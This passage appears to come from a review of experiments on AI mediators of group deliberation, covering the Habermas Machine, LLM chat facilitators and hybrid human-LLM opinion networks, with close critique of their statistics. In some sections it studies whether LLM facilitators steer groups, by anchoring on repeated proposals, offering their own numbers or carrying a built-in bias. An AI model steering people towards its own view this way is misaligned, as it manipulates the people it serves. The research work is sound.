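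### Whether the groups became less divided

To see whether people also changed their positions, the researchers asked them to rate a plain position, such as "Taxes are too high", before and after the session. The table shows the change in group agreement in percentage points. The intervals are approximate and were calculated from the published standard errors.

| Cohort | What members evaluated | Change in group agreement | 95% interval |
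|---|---|---|---|
| Main cohort 1 | Group statements | +8.6 | 4.9 to 12.3 |
| Main cohort 2 | Group statements | +9.3 | 6.4 to 12.2 |
| Main cohort 3 | Group statements | +5.9 | 2.2 to 9.6 |
| Opinion exposure | One another's opinions | −0.5 | −2.5 to 1.5 |

In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so an average gain of 8 points is equivalent to one such move in every five discussions. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first cohort. If the additional unanimous groups had all started with a 4 to 1 split, they would account for about 6 points of that cohort's 8.6-point gain.

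A comparison group is essential because random changes in opinion can look like convergence. If one person switches sides in a group split 3 to 2, agreement either rises from 20 to 60 or stays at 20. Random changes would lower agreement in unanimous groups, so the net effect depends on the mix of groups. Agreement did not rise in the opinion-exposure cohort, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains in the mediated groups.

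In the three main cohorts, the initial majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority grew in 20–26%. Neither side grew in at least 42% of rounds.

People's own accounts also suggest that most did not change their views. They reported no change after 60.3% of rounds and said they had moved closer to the group's opinion after 30.1%. Yet after two-thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original text as the best expression of their current view. Some people evidently kept their opinion but preferred the group statement, either because it expressed their view better than they had or because it was broad enough to include it.

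### The procedure or the AI

The case that mediation caused the convergence depends on the opinion-exposure cohort, which had 372 people in 75 groups. The difference between this cohort and the mediated ones was statistically significant, and the interval in the table excludes an effect as large as the one in the main cohorts. Learning the others' opinions therefore does not appear to be enough to produce the convergence.

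The comparison has weaknesses. Tessler and colleagues recruited the opinion-exposure cohort separately instead of randomly assigning people from one pool to the two procedures, so the cohorts may have differed in ways they did not measure. The tasks also differed in more than the group statement, because people in the opinion-exposure cohort wrote no critiques and read no revisions. They therefore spent less effort on each question and had less reason to reconsider it.

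People in the mediated groups had also just endorsed and ranked texts presented as their group's opinion, and some may have adjusted their final answers to match. The researchers asked for positions again only immediately after the session, so we can't tell from this study whether the convergence lasted.

In the human-mediator experiment, opinions converged to a similar degree in rounds where the group preferred the human's statement. Tessler and colleagues suggest that caucus mediation itself may produce the convergence, whoever writes the statement. This fits the relay model of the previous section, in which a human go-between has the same effect as an LLM.

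The human-mediator groups also wrote no critiques, yet they converged, so the lack of critiques is less likely to explain why the opinion-exposure groups did not. But members read the machine's statement in every round, including those that the human won, so the convergence may not be due to human mediation alone. The analysis was also exploratory, and agreement may be easier in the rounds that a human wins. Separating the effect of the procedure from that of the AI would require groups that see only human statements, a design discussed in a later section.

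The researchers also found that people who endorsed the final statement more strongly moved further towards the initial positions of the others in their group. They took this as a sign that a good statement helps people shift their views. The shift could equally be the cause of the endorsement, because people already persuaded by the others' arguments will find a shared statement easier to endorse.

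### Pressure from the majority and bias in the model

An LLM could reduce division in less welcome ways, by wearing down minorities or by pulling everyone towards its own view. To test for these, Tessler and colleagues measured the position each text expressed on a question. They used a sentence encoder, which turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, and drew a line between the numbers for "agree" and those for "disagree". An opinion's place along this line correlated at 0.64 with the position its writer had reported, so it captured about 41% of the variation in reported positions.

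On this measure, 96% of group statements fell within the range of their members' opinions. Minorities made up 29% of members on average. The first statements gave them a weight of 0.29, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques. The critique round partly makes up for what rankings leave out, because people who dislike the winning statement can explain why.

The researchers also tested whether people moved towards the majority more often when more of the statements they had read leaned that way. They found no significant relationship (estimate 0.058, 95% interval roughly −0.08 to 0.20). This counts against the idea that people moved towards the majority just because they kept reading its view. Social pressure could still have played a role, since members can tell which side is winning from a single statement labelled as the group's opinion.

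The test for model bias came from a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, an organisation that runs such assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups, without the expert evidence that usual assemblies provide. Group agreement rose again. Opinions also moved in the same direction across groups on five of the nine questions:

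| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The statistical evidence was strong for the first two and marginal for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but that shift was not significant.

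Small groups can become more united even if the population does not. On asylum, supporters went from a minority to about half of the assembly. Unless many members were neutral, the assembly was more evenly divided at the end than at the beginning, even though opinions within its small groups had moved closer together on average.

Steering by the LLM would also shift separate groups in the same direction. Tessler and colleagues tested whether more people moved towards "agree" in groups whose statements leaned further that way. They found no significant relationship and concluded that bias in the LLM did not drive the shifts. That conclusion is too strong, because the estimate of 0.11 was in the direction that steering would cause, and its interval of about −0.04 to 0.26 leaves room for a meaningful effect.

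The test would miss a bias of equal size in every group, because there would be no variation to detect, and all five shifts in the table were towards agreement with the position. It would also miss a statement that sits in the middle but repeats only one side's best argument, because the encoder places texts between "for" and "against". No second assembly met without a mediator, so any discussion of these questions might have produced the same shifts.

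### Whether this is deliberation

Deliberative democracy is the theory that political decisions gain legitimacy from public reasoning among free and equal citizens. Several of its scholars object that a system built to maximise approval does not do this kind of reasoning. Palomo Hernández gives the fullest version of the objection in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025). Participants in the experiments wrote and voted alone. They could not question each other's reasons or defend their own, so an exchange of arguments between them cannot have caused any change in their views.

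Palomo Hernández also argues that the machine misrepresents Habermas. In Habermas's theory, a real exchange of arguments requires people to be open to agreement, but it does not fail if they still disagree at the end. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes to Volpe (2025) a similar argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in reasoning together.

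Henrik Skaug Sætra, a technology ethicist, also criticizes the experiments in the CACM blog post *Computation and Deliberation* for recording endorsement and agreement but not whether people came to trust, respect or understand those they disagreed with. The closest evidence is a survey described in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, in which participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one. That essay accepts that private mediation may do little to build trust, and leaves open whether an agreement needs trust to last.

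Tessler and colleagues respond to the charge of forced consensus by arguing that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". The later essay suggests that such a statement could set out that the group agrees on X but disagrees on Y. A statement of this kind would help people who have to negotiate afterwards, and it answers the claim that the machine can only produce unity.

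If endorsement can mean "this describes our dispute fairly", as the reply claims, then high endorsement is no longer evidence that people agree on the issue. The preference for the machine's statements then shows that they were well drafted, and the only evidence for reduced division is the position ratings, which show a gain of about 8 points but had an imperfect control.

The voting rule also gives some support to Palomo Hernández's criticism that the procedure cannot end without an agreement, because a ranked election picks a winner even when every voter dislikes every candidate. Anyone who uses the winning statement as a record of common ground would therefore need to know how strongly each member endorsed it.

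Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, calls the Habermas Machine's results underdetermined. The same rankings would appear if people had reasoned their way to common ground or if the LLM had found wording that nobody minded. Flechtner proposes to tell these apart with the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as values and arguments, and rank a list of policies. For each pair of people, let c be the correlation between their ratings of the considerations and p the correlation between their rankings of the policies. Then

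DRI = 1 − 2 × (the average of |c − p| over all pairs)

Two people with c and p both at −0.5 score the maximum of 1, because they disagree about the policies as much as they disagree about the reasons. If p then rises to 0.5 and c stays at −0.5, their score falls to −1, because they now favour similar policies but disagree about the reasons as much as before. A mediator that only finds acceptable wording might produce this second pattern.

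In 12 human assemblies, the index rose by about 0.10 on average, which gives a benchmark for mediated groups. But people who copy each other's answers on both lists also score 1, so a high score should be backed by other evidence that group members thought for themselves.

### Tests by others and successors

When Palomo Hernández wrote in 2025, only the team that designed the Habermas Machine had tested it. The team has published its questions and data, so other researchers can repeat the analyses, but an independent experiment would be more informative, particularly with people who have something at stake. No policy decision was at stake in the original experiments, and the researchers had removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. The system also relies on people reporting their opinions sincerely. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that repeated users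 might learn to shift the result by misstating their opinions.

The same essay considers much larger groups. An LLM can now read thousands of opinions at once, but a statement that thousands of people approve might have little content and would be hard to check against what they wrote. The essay proposes working in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table. It would then combine the results from each cluster of ten tables, and finally the results from the ten clusters. People could check the statement at each level. The experiments used groups of at most five, so they provide no evidence on whether a resident would still endorse a statement after two further rounds of compromise with people at other tables.

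*Habermolt* gives each person an AI agent that writes and ranks statements on their behalf, to reduce the time that participation takes. This removes the steps at which people in the earlier experiments might have reconsidered their views, so agreement among the agents would not show that their owners' views had converged.

Such agents also may not change their minds as people do. In a pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave LLMs profiles based on the survey answers of real assembly members. The agents began with more varied views than the human groups, and discussion increased their agreement about the considerations but not about the policies. The human groups had converged on both, and more on the policies. Delegation depends on an agent that starts from a person's values reaching the conclusions that person would, and the pilot tested this with only three topics and two models.

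## Facilitators that join a live group chat

Unlike the Habermas Machine, whose users never talk to one another, a facilitator takes part in the group's conversation, so it must choose when to speak and whom to address as well as what to say. Randomised experiments on whether this helps a group agree have had mixed results. Facilitators made no clear difference in one experiment, while in another the share of groups that voted unanimously rose from half to about four in five.

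An earlier type of chat assistant worked with one person at a time. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle et al., 2023), a model suggested rewordings during online political discussions. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports that the suggestions improved people's ratings of the conversation and their willingness to give opponents a fair hearing. LLMs have since become fast enough to join a live discussion themselves.

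### When a group already agrees

In the charity experiments by Parisi and colleagues, each group member privately divided a budget between three charities before the group chat and again after it. In the first study, with 68 groups, three LLMs took turns as facilitator, all with the same short prompt. The second study compared unfacilitated rounds with two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version summarised the discussion. The other, called the principles-based facilitator, asked a question when it detected a common problem, such as a silent member or agreement without reasons. The groups' choices determined how $7,200 was divided between the charities, and groups that agreed more had more influence over the division.

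The consensus score builds on Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement. Each group produces nine numbers, one for each member's allocation to each charity:

α = 1 − D₁ / D₂

score = 25 + 75α

D₁ is the average squared difference between two members' allocations to the same charity, and D₂ is the average squared difference between any two of the group's nine allocations. Negative scores count as 0. If two members choose 50/30/20 and the third chooses 40/30/30, D₁ is 44, D₂ is 250 and the score is 87, close to the average group's starting score.

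The score is too low for groups that want a nearly equal split, because D₂ is then small. Three members who choose 40/30/30, 30/40/30 and 30/30/40 score 0, the same as three members who each give everything to a different charity. Parisi and colleagues also measured how much the standard deviation of the allocations fell. That measure does not have this flaw, and again the conditions differed little.

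| Second study | Average score before chat | After chat | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 88.7 | 95.9 | 7.1 |
| Summarising facilitator | 87.6 | 96.1 | 8.5 |
| Principles-based facilitator | 87.9 | 95.0 | 7.1 |

Neither facilitator produced a statistically significant improvement. Parisi and colleagues describe the effects as consistently positive, but groups gained no more with the principles-based facilitator than on their own.

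Scores in the study were so high without a facilitator that a real improvement would have been hard to see. After an unfacilitated chat, the median score was 100, the maximum, and the average was 95.9, so complete agreement in every group would have raised the average by only 4.1 points. The payout rule probably contributed to this ceiling effect, since it gave all groups a reason to agree, with or without a facilitator. The null result is therefore weak evidence about groups that would otherwise stay divided.

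### Steering by summary

The facilitators did appear to change what the groups decided. The Global Fund for Women's average share fell by 5.5 points with the principles-based facilitator and by 3.8 points with the summariser. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but the p-values were below 0.001, small enough to remain significant after correcting for tests of nine charities with two facilitators. However, if the test counted members of the same group as independent observations, it overstated the certainty of the result.

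After reading the transcripts, the researchers suggested that facilitators influence groups by repeating proposals. When a facilitator restates an unusual proposal, its numbers can become a reference point for the group, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In one discussion of two animal charities and one for orphans, participants called Bear and Alligator began with splits of 40/40/20 and 50/50/0, respectively. The facilitator, Gemini, mentioned the 50/50/0 split in five messages within a minute and a half, and all three members accepted it.

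The transcript shows how a facilitator could steer a group, but not that this group would have chosen differently without one. A participant made the proposal, and Gemini twice asked whether anyone wanted to give something to the orphans. The explanation also doesn't fit the difference between the two facilitators well. Parisi and colleagues single out the summariser for restating proposals, yet the larger shift came with the facilitator that mostly asked questions. Researchers could test the explanation directly by randomising which proposals a facilitator repeats.

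Some facilitators suggested their own numbers. GPT-5 mini, given the short prompt in the first study, opened one discussion with three sample splits, and a participant replied "option b". Such suggestions could steer a group even if the facilitator never summarised anything.

Most participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made sure everyone was heard. However, group members did not share turns more evenly. The variance in turns within a group was 2.2 without a facilitator, 2.4 with the summariser and 2.1 with the principles-based version. Parisi and colleagues call the gap between participants' impressions and their actual turn-taking an "illusion of inclusion".

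The evidence that people felt more included is limited, because it comes from people explaining why they liked a facilitator. When everyone rated how much they "felt heard and understood", the average was 4.4 out of 5 with either facilitator and 4.5 without one. Counting turns is also an incomplete measure of inclusion, since a person can speak as often as the others and still have no influence on the decision.

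### When members hold different information

In the charity task, people could agree without learning anything from each other. That is much harder in a hidden-profile task, where the group as a whole has enough information to identify the best option, but most or all members hold a part of it that favours another option. Groups often fail at such tasks because they spend their time discussing facts everyone already knows.

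In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose one of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ten ratings, and participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. For each candidate, all three members saw the same four ratings, and each member also saw two that the others didn't. The table shows how many exceptional ratings were visible from each position.

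| Information available | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Seen by member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Seen by member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Seen by member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All information combined | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member starts with a different favourite, and the group can confirm that A is best only by combining what its members know.

The facilitator ran on GPT-5 and could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member, or play devil's advocate by making the case for another candidate. Every ten seconds, the system checked for new messages. If there was one, the model scored each action from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be at that moment. For example, encouragement scored higher if someone had been silent for a while, and devil's advocacy scored higher if everyone had agreed quickly without objections. The facilitator wrote a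 message only if the highest score was above 70, and the system discarded the message if someone had posted in the meantime. In one condition, the facilitator addressed the whole group. In the other, each member had a facilitator that wrote to them privately.

The share of groups that voted unanimously for the best candidate rose from 32.6% without a facilitator to 56.5% in both facilitated conditions. Compared with groups that had no facilitator, the odds of a unanimous vote for any candidate were 4.11 times as high when the facilitator sent private messages and 4.75 times as high when it wrote to the whole group. With 46 groups in each condition, these ratios and their confidence intervals correspond to 23 unanimous groups without a facilitator, 37 with private messages and 38 with group messages, so agreement can be separated from accuracy.

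| Out of 46 groups in each condition | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 23 (50%) | 37 (80%) | 38 (83%) |
| Unanimous for the best candidate | 15 (33%) | 26 (57%) | 26 (57%) |
| Unanimous for another candidate | 8 (17%) | 11 (24%) | 12 (26%) |
| Share of unanimous groups that were correct | 65% | 70% | 68% |

Most of the improvement came from groups agreeing more often. Once a group agreed, it was about as likely to be right with a facilitator as without one. But the facilitators did more than push groups to settle on any member's favourite answer. One member in three began with the right answer, so such pushing should have made only about a third of the extra agreements correct. Instead, the facilitated conditions had 14 and 15 more unanimous groups than the control condition, and 11 more correct ones.

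In the transcripts, members revealed more private information about the best candidate when the facilitator messaged the whole group than when there was no facilitator (2.3 ratings against 1.7). When the facilitator messaged members privately, the increase was too small to distinguish from chance, yet just as many groups chose correctly. In both conditions, members sent about 60% more messages agreeing with a choice than members of unfacilitated groups did. They showed no sign of agreeing sooner, because groups in all conditions exchanged similar numbers of messages at a similar pace.

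Córdova and colleagues did not compare the facilitator with a human or a simple script. This matters because the facilitator's instructions closely fitted the task. It was not given the ratings in advance, but the version that wrote to the whole group was told which member held which kind of information. The instructions for summaries also included an example that counted each candidate's exceptional ratings so far, the count that determines the answer. A blank table for members to fill in together might have worked as well as the facilitator.

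The researchers also excluded 48 of 186 groups, mostly because someone did not cast a final vote. If facilitation affected who stayed until the end, the comparison would be biased.

### More information without better decisions

An earlier hidden-profile experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), included the missing comparisons. It asked 281 groups of five to choose a city to host a sporting event. Groups had either no facilitator, a single message asking them to share what they knew, a sixth participant as facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator, which posted every 90 seconds.

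GPT-4o was the best at drawing out information. Its groups mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than groups with no facilitator, 2.5 more than those with a human facilitator and 1.6 more than those that saw the message. In 61% of its groups, every member contributed at least one new fact, compared with 39% of groups with no facilitator. GPT-4o addressed someone by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators. Some participants appreciated this, but others felt singled out.

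The extra facts did not lead to better decisions. The best city was chosen by 31% of unfacilitated groups, 21% of groups that saw the message, 30% of those with a human facilitator and 23% of those with GPT-4o. Chance could explain these differences. Alsobay and colleagues scored the cities on the facts that came up in each chat, adding a point for each positive fact and subtracting one for each negative. On that score, the best city would have won in 60% of unfacilitated groups and 63% of groups with GPT-4o. Many groups therefore discussed enough facts to identify the best city but chose another. All five members had begun with information that favoured the same wrong city, and facts about that city were more strongly associated with the final choice.

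### Help before the discussion, and new arguments during it

An AI can also prepare people for a discussion without joining it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 people to spend seven minutes talking with a chatbot about their view of a policy, writing answers to similar questions on their own, or watching an unrelated video. The chatbot was instructed to ask about assumptions and opposing views without trying to persuade. Participants then discussed the policy in 391 groups of three, with no AI present.

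The main outcome was the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed to judge debates. Groups earn points for behavior such as explaining their reasons, respecting counterarguments and looking for common ground. Groups prepared by the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected in writing. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The benefit appeared in the 303 groups whose members disagreed at the start and was absent in the other 88.

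Google's Gemma 4 31B both acted as the chatbot and scored the discussions, so it might have favoured ways of arguing that people had picked up from it. Its scores for whole groups correlated at 0.88 with those of another Google model, and its scores for individual messages correlated at 0.70 with those of human raters. These correlations suggest that the scoring is generally reliable, but they don't rule out a small bias, which could matter because the effect is also small.

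Better discussion did not clearly lead to more agreement. On a seven-point scale, the distance between the two most extreme opinions in a group shrank during the chat by 0.37 after the video, 0.45 after writing and 0.56 after the chatbot. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot prepared people to build deeper consensus. But the p-value for the video groups implies a standard error of about 0.14. If the standard error for the chatbot groups is similar, the difference of 0.19 between the video and chatbot groups has a standard error of about 0.20, so chance could easily produce it. These figures also leave out the changes in opinion that happened during the reflection, before the chat began.

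The chatbot did lead some people to change their minds sooner. Before the group discussion began, 30% of those who had used it gave a different answer from their first one, compared with 23% after writing and 17% after the video. By the end, people in all three conditions had moved about equally far. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing acceleration, but it shows only that individuals reconsidered sooner, not that groups agreed sooner.

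Vuk and colleagues tested the opposite approach, a bot called ArgumentBot that brings new arguments into the chat. In two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people in the UK, groups of four or five discussed whether to use AI in healthcare. The bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments based on a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, it posted an argument that nobody had mentioned.

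In the first experiment, people made an average of 16.2 distinct arguments in groups with the bot and 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, the average was 15.4 without the bot and between 16.2 and 17.4 with it, depending on whether it appeared as a participant or moderator and whether its name included "AI". These counts exclude the bot's own messages, but it introduced three arguments per discussion and the gain was at most two, so people may simply have repeated some of what it said. Telling people that the bot was an AI made no significant difference.

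People did not participate more equally with ArgumentBot. In the second experiment, participants generally felt that different views were less well represented, even though the discussion contained more arguments. Vuk and colleagues did not measure whether opinions converged, so it is unclear whether the new arguments helped people find common ground or gave each side more reasons to disagree.

### Why the results differ

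| Experiment | Did members start out divided? | Was there a correct answer? | Reward | Agreement with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parisi and colleagues | Slightly | No | More influence for groups that agreed | No significant change |
| Alsobay and colleagues | No, all leaned towards the same city | Yes, by the researchers' scoring | Flat payment | Almost all groups unanimous in every condition |
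| Córdova and colleagues | Yes, three different favourites | Yes, by a rule that members knew | Bonus for a unanimous correct vote | Unanimous votes rose from 50% to 80–83% |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, in 303 of 391 groups | No | Small bonus for active members | No clear difference |
| Vuk and colleagues | Not reported | No | Payment for taking part | Not measured |

Facilitators increased agreement in Córdova and colleagues' experiment, where agreement had the most room to increase because half of the unfacilitated groups failed to agree. Parisi and colleagues' groups were already close to the maximum. In 254 of Alsobay and colleagues' 281 groups, all members named the same city as the group's choice. They were reporting the group's decision rather than voting themselves, so even a member who had lost the argument would have named that city.

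Room to improve cannot be the whole explanation, since most of Li and colleagues' groups also began divided. Whether the question has a correct answer probably matters too. When members know that the best candidate is the one with the most exceptional ratings, everyone who sees the full list should choose the same one, so sharing information also produces agreement. But facts alone cannot settle whether a charity should get 30% or 50% of a budget, or how much privacy to give up for better policing.

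Members' initial preferences and information also affect whether agreement is useful. In each of Córdova and colleagues' groups, one person already favoured the best candidate and could argue for that candidate. In Alsobay and colleagues' groups, everyone's information favoured the same wrong city, so a facilitator that made agreement easier would have helped them make the wrong choice.

The facilitators also differed. Some mainly added structure by summarising, counting or inviting quiet people to speak, while ArgumentBot added information. Structure alone does not explain the results, because Alsobay and colleagues also told GPT-4o to keep track of pros and cons. But GPT-4o posted on a timer, in messages that averaged 79 words, and had no instruction to challenge an early consensus. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model that posted only when it predicted that a message would be useful.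 Because the two studies differ in so many ways, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

Some participants may have voted with their group to earn a bonus rather than because they agreed. Córdova and colleagues paid each person $2.80, plus $1.50 if all three voted for the best candidate. The bonus was the same in every condition, so it cannot by itself explain the difference between them, but it may have made the facilitator more effective. Once a summary showed the group leaning towards A, someone who still preferred B had a financial reason to vote for A. Paying people for their own correct vote, whatever the others chose, would remove that reason and show how many had changed their minds.

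## Networks in which people and models pass on opinions

Everyone in a group chat can read every message, but people in a larger network often see an opinion only after others have picked it up and reworded it. Gaubert and colleagues' experiment with a small network of this kind is the most direct test so far of whether mixing LLM agents with people reduces polarisation. They call the results preliminary because they tested only one question and ran the all-human and hybrid networks once each.

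### One turn in the network

The network is a five-by-five grid, and each position holds one short statement about whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. Gaubert and colleagues wanted a question that would engage people without dividing them politically. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote 12 "yes" statements, which started in the upper part of the grid, and 12 "no" statements, which started in the lower part.

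A person's turn goes as follows:

1. The person reads the question, the latest statements from the positions directly above, below, left and right, and the latest statement from their own position. That makes three statements in a corner, four at an edge and five elsewhere.
2. They choose the answer that the group would be most likely to agree with.
3. The screen shows their choice for one minute.
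4. They rewrite it to reflect what the group would probably accept, in at least five words.
5. The new text replaces the old statement at that position. The person leaves, and somebody else takes the position in the next round.

The all-human network had 200 people, and the hybrid network combined 100 people with 100 turns by Grok 4 Fast, a version of the model built into X. In a third condition, Grok took every turn. Participants did not know whether a person or an AI had written the statements they saw. Claude then labelled each statement as positive, negative or neutral.

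A statement can move only one position per round, so it needs at least four rounds to get from the top row to the bottom and eight to get between opposite corners. The experiment therefore ended in the first round in which every starting statement could have reached every position. If the 14 yes statements fill the grid from the top, 15 of the 25 people in the first round see only one side of the argument.

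### The results

| Network | Runs | Final polarisation index | Final neighbour correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-human | 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Grok only (average) | 21 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Hybrid | 1 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

Polarisation fell from about 0.99 in all three conditions, and it fell furthest in the hybrid network. The hybrid network also had the highest neighbour correlation, which measures clustering, though Gaubert and colleagues treat it as another sign of agreement. This correlation tended to fall in every condition, so it may have stayed highest in the hybrid network because statements there mixed the least.

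With only 25 positions, few combinations of labels produce any given score. For the all-human network, the only combination that rounds to 0.45 is 13 neutral statements, eight on one side and four on the other. In the hybrid network, the negative statements disappeared during the experiment, so a score of 0.20 means either 18 positive and seven neutral statements, or seven positive and 18 neutral.

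Four statements therefore account for most of the difference. If the all-human network's smaller camp had been neutral, its score would have been 0.22 instead of 0.45. The hybrid network's score is just as sensitive. If Claude had labelled one neutral statement negative, that score would have risen from 0.20 to 0.30 in the first case and to 0.26 in the second.

The task also encourages neutral statements. Someone who sees both yes and no answers and has to guess what the whole group would accept has good reason to pick or write something that covers both. One of the later statements in the all-human network recommends a diverse diet, which hardly anyone would reject. Statements like this lower the polarisation index even though they don't answer the question.

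### How much single runs vary

The Grok-only condition is the only one with repeated runs under the same instructions, so it is the only direct evidence of how much the final score varies by chance. Its average was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.49. Such an interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the average, and the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. So

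standard error ≈ (0.49 − 0.22) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.07

standard deviation ≈ 0.07 × √21 ≈ 0.3

Another number in the paper confirms this. Gaubert and colleagues report that two versions of the Grok-only network differed by 0.21, or 0.72 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.29.

Scores from runs of the same Grok-only network thus have a standard deviation of about 0.3, which is larger than the 0.25 gap between the all-human and hybrid networks. Either of those two networks' scores would have been ordinary for a Grok-only run. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.3 × √2, or 0.42. If networks that include people vary as much as Grok-only ones, two runs of an identical network would differ by 0.25 or more roughly half the time.

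The neighbour correlation is no more reliable. It differs by 0.48 between the all-human and hybrid networks, which is close to the standard deviation of about 0.44 between Grok-only runs, calculated by the same method.

A gap of 0.25 between two single runs would reach the usual 5% level of significance only if the standard deviation were about 0.09 or lower, less than a third of Grok's. Networks of people might vary less than networks of Grok, but evidence from people gives little reason to expect a standard deviation that low. In two experiments with 4,581 people in total, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019, *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*) put participants into separate "worlds" and asked whether they agreed with statements on social issues. According to *The marginal majority effect*, which reanalyses one of the datasets, participants in eight of the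 worlds learned whether Republicans or Democrats in their own world were more in favour of each statement. Two further worlds served as controls.

Republicans adopted some positions in one world that Democrats opposed, and the parties switched sides on them in another. Anyone who had run only one world would have mistaken its pattern for a stable difference between the parties. A single run of the red meat network could be misleading in the same way.

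### What changed when Grok gave its own opinion

Gaubert and colleagues also ran the Grok-only network 21 times with Grok instructed to choose and rewrite statements according to its own opinion, rather than judge what the group would accept. The results of the two versions diverged after the fourth round.

| Instruction to Grok | Final polarisation index (95% interval) | Final neighbour correlation (95% interval) |
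|---|---|---|
| What would the group accept? | 0.36 (0.22 to 0.49) | 0.33 (0.13 to 0.51) |
| What is your own opinion? | 0.57 (0.45 to 0.70) | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.53) |

The difference in polarisation is statistically significant (p = 0.019) and is the paper's best-supported comparison. Changing the wording changed the score by 0.21, nearly as much as the difference between the all-human and hybrid networks. No human network received the own-opinion instruction, so the experiment cannot show whether people would converge on what they believe as well as on what they expect others to accept.

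The effect of wording also makes the hybrid network harder to interpret, because people and agents worked under different conditions. Grok received an explanation of the experiment and could see its neighbours' statements again while it rewrote its choice, but people had neither. An agent that can see all five statements can easily write a sentence that combines them, whereas a person working from memory is more likely to adjust the one they chose. This difference in information could explain some of the hybrid network's low score. Giving people the same reminder would remove the difference.

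Grok might also have had a built-in opinion. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found that LLMs in networks tend to drift back towards an innate opinion on the topic. Including that opinion in their mathematical model reduced its average error by up to 88%. Grok's statements often cited authorities such as the World Health Organization, so a built-in tendency to answer "yes" could explain why the negative statements disappeared from the hybrid network.

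The Grok-only runs are evidence against a strong version of this explanation. If Grok held a firm view on red meat, the networks where it was asked for its own opinion should have converged on that view, but they stayed more divided. Some of the runs with the group instruction also kept both sides until the end, because the average index was 0.36 and the index cannot exceed 0.25 once one side is gone.

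That average also looks high compared with the results of Yazici and colleagues, whose LLM networks usually came close to consensus. Eight rounds may have been too few for Grok's networks to do the same.

### Opinions without owners

The paper's graphs show how the statements at each position changed, but not whether anyone changed their mind, because each person took only one turn and nobody stated a personal view before or after it. Someone who believes that red meat is harmless, for example, may have passed on a warning about cancer because their neighbours seemed to favour it.

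In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, groups keep disagreeing because people stay attached to their first opinions. People in this network had no earlier answer or reputation to defend. That probably makes opinions in all three networks easier to change than those in a real community, and it removes the resistance that a successful mediator would have to overcome.

Keeping the same people for all eight rounds would restore that resistance, but they would get tired, remember earlier statements and perhaps work out which neighbours were agents. With a new person at each turn, the researchers can be sure that any influence from earlier rounds came through the text.

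### Counting the agents' statements

The hybrid network's score includes Grok's statements, so it can make people look more united than they are. But if no negative statements remained in this run, the people's statements were all positive or neutral, and their own score was at most 0.25. That is still below the all-human network's 0.45, so the agents' statements cannot account for the whole gap.

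Scoring the people separately would not fully isolate their opinions, however, because they chose from their neighbours' statements, and Grok had written about half of those. If Grok stops passing on negative statements, the people next to it have fewer of them to choose from, whatever they think about red meat. The hybrid network's texts show both influences, referring to scientific studies but in a more conversational style than Grok's. Only asking each person privately would separate their opinions from the statements available to them.

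Experiments that track people and agents separately show how much the distinction between them can matter. In *Testing the limits of large language models in debating humans* (Flamino, Modi and colleagues, 2025), students and LLM agents debated which of four diets best combines nutrition with concern for the climate. Each game had six players, who talked in pairs for up to an hour and could change their choice after every conversation. Players earned points for persuading others and for finishing with the most popular choice. Ten games had only people, ten had only agents, and 17 had places for three people and three agents.

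| Who could change their choice, and after talking to whom | Changed | Did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Person, after talking to a person (all-human games) | 32 | 218 |
| Person, after talking to an agent | 4 | 130 |
| Agent, after talking to a person | 43 | 91 |

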